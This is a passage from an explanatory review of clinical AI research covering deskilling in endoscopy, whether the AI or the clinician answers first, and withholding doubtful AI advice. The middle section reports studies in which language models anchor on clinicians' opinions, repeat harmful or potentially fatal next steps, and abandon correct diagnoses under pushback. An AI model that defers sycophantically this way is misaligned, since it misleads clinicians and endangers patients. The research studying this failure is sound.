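Mori told Scientific American in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." The most common proposal is to schedule sessions without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, want such sessions for trainees.

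The Polish centres had in effect already adopted this remedy. The AI was off for 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) in the second period, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, yet the unaided detection rate still fell. The Japanese centre had a similar mix and saw no fall. Neither study included endoscopists who used AI all the time, so neither can show whether the unaided work preserved any skill. A trial could randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI constantly and others to have one AI-off day a week, then test everyone without AI.

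Clinicians could also make their own read before seeing the AI's, so that they practise the whole task on every case, whatever the effect on accuracy. This is easy with an X-ray but awkward in a live colonoscopy, where the endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether reading first helps clinicians retain their skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a non-medical experiment that measured people's accuracy in each session before the AI helped them. Their accuracy didn't detectably improve over time, so answering first may not be enough to build a skill.

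Regular testing without AI would at least reveal a loss of skill. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), recommends monitoring the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI. It also suggests that hospitals might need a period without AI (a washout) to see how AI affects endoscopists, and might consider withdrawing the AI if it does harm. Van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

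The test has to be done with the AI off. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone. But testing only after a washout period of several weeks without AI could also miss the problem. If the decline in Poland came from inattention that fades when the AI is gone, such a test would not detect it, even though patients seen on occasional AI-off days would still be getting worse examinations.

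Testing individual endoscopists is also difficult because it takes many procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, at the usual significance level, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and another 800 after. With only 100, chance could move the rate by nine points in either direction. A hospital would have to pool results from its endoscopists or test them on a standard set of videos. None of the colonoscopy studies examined whether regular testing helps endoscopists keep their skills.

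### When a skill can safely lapse

When a tool reliably takes over a task, clinicians practise it less and turn their attention to other things. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation, and think that talk of deskilling misses part of it. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The researchers consider this shift unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

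The argument against keeping everyone in practice is strongest when the AI is almost always available. Suppose it is down for 1% of colonoscopies and endoscopists do 6 points worse without it. Then 6 patients in every 10,000 miss out on a detection. If the AI adds even one point to the detection rate the rest of the time, 99 patients gain one. On these invented numbers, rare outages don't justify keeping everyone in practice, but the calculation doesn't cover losing the tool permanently. Scientific American describes accountants who lost an automated system after more than a decade and found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

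People must also be able to tell when the AI has failed. An outage is obvious, but an endoscopist who watches only for the software's boxes will miss a polyp it doesn't mark. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices don't warn endoscopists who have left part of the bowel lining out of view or withdrawn the camera too quickly. The software's benefit is also smaller or less consistent for flat, serrated growths than for ordinary adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. It would perhaps be acceptable for endoscopists to get worse at spotting small adenomas in plain view, which the software marks well, but not at the careful search that finds everything else. It may be hard to lose the first skill without the second, since both depend on looking closely at the same screen.

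## Who goes first: AI as first opinion or second opinion

Answering before seeing the AI's answer gives clinicians practice, but it can also change their final answer, sometimes for the worse. When the AI answers first, clinicians may anchor on its mistakes, but when they answer first, they may reject its good advice because people are reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI as first opinion with AI as second opinion among 70 US physicians working with a customised version of GPT-4.

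### Two orders, one AI

The trial was a vignette study run between December 2024 and January 2025. In it, 39 residents (physicians still in specialist training) and 31 fully qualified physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each spent an hour on up to six written cases drawn from real patients, completing 254 cases in total. The researchers gave the model standing instructions to list five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, suggest seven next steps and then compare its analysis with the physician's. They did not train it further.

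In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system, read the AI's analysis and then wrote their answers. In the AI-second group, physicians first wrote a full set of answers using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers.

The system could also combine the two opinions in a synthesis, a table of all the candidate diagnoses that showed whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the AI about anything in the synthesis. The AI-second group got the synthesis straight away, except in the 10% of cases where the system failed to produce it, while for the AI-first group it was optional.

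Graders who didn't know where the answers came from scored each case out of 19, much as in the Lahore trial. Four points were for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions.

| | AI first | AI second | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 | The same 43, before seeing the AI |
| Cases | 108 | 146 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
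| Gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | – |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | – |

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its first answers, so part of that group's gain could have come from going over the case again.

### How much the order mattered

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so this result doesn't show that the two orders are equally good. The interval is consistent with anything from a small advantage for putting the AI second to an advantage for putting it first that is as large as the AI-second group's whole gain from having AI.

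On the actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. According to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), this result comes from a t-test, which treats every case as independent. But each physician did several cases, and the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

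The AI-second group also recorded answers before and after the advice, so we can count the changes. The score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases 13, with 11 of the 12 decreases being a single point. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88. We can't make the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians did not record their answers before reading the AI's analysis.

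Physicians who used the AI as a second opinion took 57 seconds longer per case than those who used it as a first opinion, but the difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians from the second-opinion group who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

Neither group scored higher than the AI alone. The paper reports the AI's score as 87% in the results section, 90% in the abstract and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The abstract probably rounds the median, while the 87% is an average. All three figures come from only 30 AI answers, five for each case.

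Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the physicians' improvement, because ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians with the same cases in the earlier 50-physician trial that Sánchez reviews. That is plausible, but the new trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4. Its physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never tried a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

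A more serious limitation is that the researchers, unlike the Lahore team, didn't plant any wrong advice. The AI was usually right, so a physician who copied it would have outscored the average of either group. The AI-first group's small lead could therefore have come from anchoring on answers that happened to be right. The trial provides little evidence about which order protects patients when the AI is wrong.

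### The AI anchors on the clinician

The AI-second group had a further disadvantage because these physicians pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The model had standing instructions to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but a language model generates each word from all the text it has received, so the answers could still influence its analysis.

Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group to see whether the physicians' answers had influenced the model. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases, where the model hadn't received anyone's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

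The AI therefore agreed with these physicians partly because their opinions had influenced it. The trial didn't compare order alone, because only the AI-first physicians consistently received an independent opinion from the AI. An independent second opinion might have done better than 82%.

Repeating a physician's ideas does harm only if the ideas are bad and the AI misses the right answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of bad ideas. They used 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 versions of eight language models, some of which reasoned more than others before answering. Each version was given the case alone, the case with an expert's notes that included the correct diagnosis, and the case with a misguided clinician's notes that omitted it. The researchers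 ran each combination 20 times.

With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must be copying, since the notes contained the answer. With the misguided notes, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions.

Losses varied widely between models, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to essentially none for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it. When Lopez and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the Everett cases, giving it the clinician's answers raised the share of its lists that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%. The strong anchoring in the Everett trial seems to be due in large part to an older model, although most of the newer ones also showed some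 anchoring.

The misguided notes also proposed next steps that expert clinicians had rated for their potential to harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies:

- Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also threw out about a fifth of the helpful steps.
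- Adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models they tested, without losing the benefit of expert notes. It didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

An AI may also change its answer when a clinician argues with it. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one in 97% of runs. The GPT-5 versions that used reasoning did so in about 6% to 7% of runs, but when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched only about 27% of the time. A physician therefore can't learn much from whether an AI comes to agree with them.

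### Keeping the two opinions apart

The obvious solution is to have the model answer before it receives the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" approach for models that are easily swayed. It doesn't require the clinician to *see* the AI's answer first, since software can run the model early and hide the result:

1. The software sends the model the facts of the case, without the clinician's working diagnosis, and stores the answer out of sight.
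2. The clinician makes an independent read and records the likely diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps.
3. The software locks both answers and displays them side by side.
4. The model, now with both answers, lists where they agree and disagree and what evidence would settle each disagreement.
5. The clinician keeps or revises the original answer, and the record preserves every version.

The model can work while the clinician is thinking, so this needn't add any waiting. One variant serves as a safety net, showing nothing unless the clinician's finished decision looks unsafe. Both original answers should stay on the screen throughout, because the model could shift its answer toward the clinician's once it has both.

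Sending the model only the facts is easy with a vignette but hard with a real patient, because medical notes are full of the clinician's opinions and even the list of tests reveals what the clinician suspected. A hospital could at least check for anchoring by running the model with and without the clinician's answer and comparing the two lists it produces, which is essentially what Lopez and colleagues did. Neither they nor Everett and colleagues tested the full design with clinicians.

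### Radiologists who read first

AI that reads scans usually works from the image alone, so a radiologist's opinion can't influence it. That makes radiology a good place to study how the AI's answer influences the clinician. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to look for 33 possible findings in each. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise them.

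The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. A finding rated 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one rated 59%, so a sudden jump in reporting at that line suggests that the triangle influenced radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Those who read the images first reported 25% and 40%. The order mattered mainly for less serious findings, and made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with a triangle on findings that needed urgent care.

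The AI had little effect on the eight radiologists who made their own judgments before seeing its answers. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 94% for the AI, so they rejected many correct answers from the AI. The group that saw the AI's answers from the start reached 91%.

For the findings on which radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues also report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

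| | AI shown with the image | Radiologist reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the AI at once gained two points when it was right and cost four when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then

advantage of showing the AI at once = 2a − 4(1 − a) percentage points

This is zero when *a* is two-thirds. If the AI is more accurate than that, showing its answer at once gives higher overall accuracy, and if it is less accurate, having the radiologist read first does. The exact threshold means little, because with so few radiologists both differences could be due to chance. But the calculation shows why a trial with a very good AI, such as Everett's, will tend to find higher accuracy when the AI goes first, even if that order makes the AI's rare errors more dangerous. The calculation also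 counts all errors equally.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer did not measurably slow the radiologists, who averaged 191 seconds per image, compared with 189 when they saw the answer first. However, they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That reluctance is a drawback because disagreement between two readers is one of the best signs that a case needs another look.

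Evidence from human patients on reading time is also inconclusive. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans. Using the AI as a second reader added an average of 78 seconds per scan, but the confidence interval ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. When radiologists used the AI during the read, the interval extended several minutes in both directions.

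### Serial and concurrent use

A more recent experiment with a language model, PULSE, found nearly the opposite pattern of agreement. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE on 82 published endocrinology cases, many of them very rare diseases. In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then revised their answers after reading PULSE's. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

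| | Correct top diagnosis | Correlation with PULSE's answers |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% | – |
| Junior specialists without AI (average) | 34.6% | – |
| Five specialists, serial use | 47.6% to 56.1% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Three specialists, concurrent use | 45.1% to 59.8% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Three residents, concurrent use | 48.8% to 62.2% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Accuracy was similar in both arrangements. But the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up closer to it, whereas the radiologists who read first had stayed further from it. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians converge on the AI's answer when they see it late, but treat it as one source among several when they have it from the start.

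Case difficulty might be a better explanation. The endocrinologists got most of these cases wrong when working alone and probably knew they were guessing, so they had good reason to switch. After seeing PULSE's answers, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. The radiologists were doing a familiar job and had less reason to doubt themselves. The physicians in the two arrangements may also have differed, since Huang and colleagues had only five in one and six in the other and included residents in only one.

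None of the five specialists in serial use did better than PULSE alone. A few physicians in concurrent use did, but the best was only four cases ahead. Independence also has a drawback when the AI is stronger than the physician. In concurrent use, physicians were right where PULSE was wrong in 4% to 17% of cases, but wrong where PULSE was right in 7% to 24%.

### When the AI is wrong

Studies outside medicine have tested the order with deliberately wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. In the first of two experiments, the AI was right about two cases and wrong about the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgment. A randomised experiment with trainee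 teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, also found that answering first gave some protection from bad recommendations. The paper warns that committing to an answer might also make people cling to it when the AI is right. (Answering first is a kind of cognitive forcing, since it makes people think before they can accept advice.)

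Answering before seeing the AI's output gives clinicians only partial protection against its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants interpreted images on their own before seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points for students. The Everett trial also suggests this, since the physician had answered first in all of the 8% of cases that got worse.

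Seeing bad advice first does not always lead to bad decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care physicians how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in six hard cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Following the AI's recommendation every time would have produced the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. When the recommendation came with the case, physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% when they had no AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

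These physicians were still anchored to some extent. They were about 19 percentage points more likely than physicians without the AI to choose the exact treatment it recommended, and this shift was no smaller when the recommendation was poor. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as a little more fluid or a slightly lower dose, and these adjustments were often improvements. Most diagnoses can't be adjusted this way, because there is no halfway point between, for example, a stroke and a migraine. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test whether deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation would have helped.

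### How jurors and patients see the order

The order may affect a clinician's legal risk even when it makes no difference to the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical case. A 50-year-old with stroke symptoms has a brain scan, and the AI correctly flags it as abnormal. The radiologist disagrees and reports no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous when there is bleeding, and suffers permanent brain damage.

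Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan without the AI and then again with it, 74 (52.9%) decided the same. The second figure is close to the 56.3% that AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives for a radiologist who didn't use AI, although this experiment had no such group.

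The experiment didn't examine the jurors' reasons. They may have taken a recorded first read as evidence that the radiologist took care, or two looks may just sound more thorough than one. The effect matters because the risk of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, according to Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A radiologist who had read the scan independently might feel freer to disagree.

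These participants read a short description online instead of hearing evidence and arguing with each other as a real jury would. They also considered only a case in which the AI was right. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. If the record shows that a radiologist found the bleeding but changed the report after an all-clear from the AI, a jury might be harsher than if there had been no first read. Jurors' views also matter less in some countries, because *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that court-appointed experts determine liability there.

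Patients seem to prefer a doctor who assesses the case before seeing the AI's output. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 members of the German public to imagine themselves in four eye consultations. When the doctor looked at the AI's output and the patient's images at the same time, participants trusted the decision less if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted features of the image. When the doctor first assessed the images independently, the type of AI made no significant difference to trust.

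## Withholding doubtful AI advice: an experiment with 259 clinicians

Whichever opinion comes first, the clinician still sees the AI's mistakes. Selective prediction is meant to prevent some of them from being shown, by withholding the answers most likely to mislead and notifying the clinician that it has done so. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians repeatedly complained that AI always produces an answer, even where a physician would remain unsure. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist said. Selective prediction would address this complaint.

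### How an AI chooses what to withhold

The idea goes back to Chow's work in 1970 on classifiers that may refuse to answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, describe a simple modern version that looks for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. The model gives each photograph a score *m* between 0 (no animal) and 1 (an animal), and the system follows this rule:

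if θ₁ ≤ *m* ≤ θ₂, ask a person; otherwise, use the model's answer

The designers try many pairs of thresholds on photographs with known answers. They keep the pair that makes the person and the model most accurate together, without sending people more than a set share of the photographs. In past data, the model was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%, while a perfect choice between the two would have been right 99.4% of the time. Bondi and colleagues chose to defer 1% of the photographs. (Their AI settles the other 99% alone, whereas in the medical experiments below a clinician decides every case and the AI withholds only its advice.)

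Researchers usually estimate the benefit of withholding doubtful AI advice by simulation. They collect people's answers with and without AI, then substitute the unaided answer wherever the AI would have withheld its own. A 2023 study did this under the name AI suppression. Forty clinicians looked for tears of a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings with AI, a clinician who was right without AI was wrong after seeing the AI's wrong answer. These made up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes made with AI, yet all the clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

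The researchers then worked out the range of AI scores that was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. Sixteen scans fell within it. Hiding the AI's answer on those scans would, by their estimate, have cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77 and lost only 27 of 833 helpful corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it uses the same scans that determined the range. It also rests on an assumption that most simulations of selective prediction share:

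P(clinician right, told that the AI is withholding its answer) = P(clinician right, no AI)

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption by asking people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred on all of them. Depending on the photograph, participants saw no message, the AI's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, or both the prediction and the notice. The notice alone significantly improved their accuracy. The assumption was therefore wrong, but people did better than it implied, perhaps because the notice prompted them to look harder. The result may not carry over to medicine, where the question is often more complex than whether an animal is present because a patient can have several diseases at once.

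### Three possible diagnoses, some of them hidden

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested the assumption with clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. Their preregistered vignette study used the records of 45 patients who had been in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of them or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to establish the correct diagnoses.

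The 259 participants were physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who care for such patients in nine US states. Each worked through nine cases that included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a diagnosis. They then chose which of three treatments, if any, they would give: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD.

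Everyone did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 participants to see all three of the AI's scores for each patient and 134 to see only some of them. Where the AI withheld a score, the second group read "the model defers to you." Before starting, this group had to correctly answer a question checking that they understood the message meant the AI was giving no opinion either way.

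The AI was a working model trained on X-rays and hospital records. It made 135 predictions (three for each patient) and got 75% right. Jabbour and colleagues picked out 28 predictions for 23 patients, nearly all of them wrong, and hid them from the second group. Each participant had three cases with at least one of these predictions and three with none. The main results cover only decisions about the conditions in those 28 predictions.

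| | Without AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treated without needing it) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (needed treatment, didn't get it) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| False negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

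(These are estimates from statistical models, not raw proportions, so the overall error rate doesn't have to lie between the two kinds of error.)

Seeing wrong advice lowered the clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points. Withholding it reduced the loss to seven points, which could be due to chance. Unnecessary treatment returned almost exactly to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong advice. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians working without AI would have missed 31 and those told that the AI was deferring would have missed 42, a statistically significant difference.

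The results for diagnosis are more encouraging. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had used to plan the size of the study, recovered almost fully, from 53% to 62%. Missed diagnoses were seven points more common than without AI, but that difference was not significant. The 2025 abstract gives relative increases of 18% for missed diagnoses (from 39% to 46%) and 35% for missed treatments (from 31% to 42%).

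The cases without AI always came first, which is a weakness of the design. The experiment randomized only whether participants saw the wrong advice or had it withheld, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with no AI. General tiredness seems unlikely to explain the result, because the same clinicians later improved on conditions where the AI's score was visible and mostly right.

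### Why clinicians still undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Or they may have thought first of the conditions whose scores they could see, and paid less attention to the hidden one. (Psychologists call this availability bias, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.)

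If clinicians took silence to mean "no", they should have diagnosed the hidden conditions less often in both sick and healthy patients. The diagnoses fit this pattern: compared with no AI, false positives fell by seven points and false negatives rose by seven. The treatment decisions fit less well, because clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment but treated no fewer of those who didn't. That looks like poorer judgment rather than greater caution. The comprehension question is also weak evidence against the explanation, since someone can pass a test at the start of a survey and still misinterpret a blank space several cases later.

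Withholding some scores did not increase unnecessary treatment of the visible conditions, which it also should have done if availability bias made those conditions come to mind too easily. The rate was 23% without AI, 17% when the AI showed every score and 16% when it withheld some. This is evidence against a strong form of the bias, but most of the visible scores belonged to patients for whom the AI withheld nothing. A fairer test would look only at patients with both visible and hidden scores.

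Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld advice (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). Unsure clinicians may be inclined to hold off on treatment, which would lead to missed treatments even without the other two mechanisms.

Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations. The first replaces "the model defers to you" with wording that is harder to misread, such as "Pneumonia not assessed. Please assess it yourself." If missed treatments then fell to 31%, misreading would be the likely cause. The second hides all three scores whenever one is doubtful, which removes the contrast between visible and hidden conditions. That would bring the design closer to the one Bondi and colleagues tested, but it would also hide some good advice.

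### Profession and experience

Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with physician assistants and nurse practitioners, but the study was too small to test the differences formally, so these results are exploratory. The 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost 18 points of treatment accuracy when they saw the wrong advice and regained 13 when the AI withheld it. The 191 physicians lost 10 points and regained 2. Missed treatments remained about 10 points above the level without AI in both groups.

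Experience with decision support tools seemed to matter more. Among the 181 participants who had never used one, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI withheld its advice. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. There are three reasons to doubt that this shows clinicians getting used to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. The experienced participants were older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. The survey question covered any "clinical decision support tool", which could include a simple drug alert. The experienced participants' missed diagnoses also rose from 40% to 45%, not much less than the rise from 39% to 47% in the other group.

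### A flag that doesn't know the right answers

Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so no hospital could withhold advice as accurately. They did this to measure how clinicians react to withheld advice separately from how well a computer can choose what to withhold. Only three of the 28 withheld predictions (about 11%) were right. Of the 107 predictions that stayed visible, about 91% were right and around ten were wrong.

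A real system has to flag doubtful answers without the correct diagnosis to check them against. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right, and the flag hides 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. The clinicians' accuracy in this example comes from the treatment decisions in the experiment, but the numbers of predictions are invented.

| Prediction | Number | Clinicians right if they see it | Clinicians right if it is withheld | Change in correct decisions |
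|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, withheld | 120 | 50% | 55% | +6 |
| Right, withheld | 120 | 81% | 76% | −6 |
| Wrong, still shown | 80 | 50% | – | 0 |
| Right, still shown | 680 | 81% | – | 0 |

The flag catches most of the AI's errors and achieves nothing overall, because hiding good advice costs as much as hiding bad advice gains. (The 76% is the clinicians' accuracy without any AI. If being told about the withheld advice makes them miss more treatments, the true cost is higher.) In general, if withholding a wrong prediction gains *G* points of accuracy and withholding a right one loses *L*, the flag is worth using only when

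share of withheld predictions that are wrong > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For treatment, *G* and *L* are both five points, so the flag helps only if more than half of the advice it hides is wrong. For diagnosis, *G* is nine points and *L* is six, so the threshold is 40%. In the experiment, 89% of the hidden advice was wrong.

This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same flag would hide 30 wrong predictions and about 143 right ones, so only 17% of the withheld advice would be wrong. Clinicians would make about six fewer correct treatment decisions per thousand than if they saw all the advice. The calculation counts all errors equally, which a hospital shouldn't do if withholding advice reduces unnecessary treatment but leaves pneumonia patients without antibiotics.

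*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated more realistic flags using emergency department records from hospitals in Nashville and Boston. The AI predicted at triage which patients would soon need intensive care or die, and at discharge which would return within 30 days. The study used three "auditor" models to identify doubtful predictions, two by predicting errors and one by predicting high uncertainty. Brown and colleagues took the clinicians' own decisions from the records and assumed that clinicians would accept the AI's advice only if it indicated that the patient was worse off than they had thought. In those cases, they assumed clinicians would always accept the advice for patients who were old, had complex conditions or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time for others.

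The results are scores for how well each arrangement ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | Together, all advice shown | Together, best of three auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
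| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |

Withholding advice helped at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the AI, and did harm at triage, where they were worse. Even at discharge in Boston, clinicians did best with no AI. These results come from simulations that use a fixed rule for human behaviour and assume that clinicians who see no advice decide as before. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how users interpret missing advice. They also warn that clinicians who learn that doubtful advice is withheld may put more trust in the advice they do see. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, more of the visible advice will be wrong when clinicians have stopped questioning it.

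Cases where the AI's advice is doubtful also tend to be hard for people, so withholding it means clinicians make some of their most difficult decisions without AI help. Without AI, the clinicians in the Jabbour experiment made correct treatment decisions 76% of the time for conditions that the AI mostly got right, but only 62% of the time for those that it mostly got wrong.

### Showing the doubt instead

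An AI could also display every answer with a measure of its confidence. This is useful only if the measure is calibrated, meaning that answers shown with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A calibrated score lets the clinician tell a coin toss from a fairly good guess, which isn't possible when doubtful answers are hidden. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends showing pathologists calibrated confidence and having the AI abstain when its confidence is low or the sample is unlike those it learned from.

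The most detailed test of a confidence display is *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed vial matched the prescription. Each made 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a histogram of the AI's confidence in its answer.

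| Pharmacists' correct decisions | Without AI | Plain advice | Advice with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
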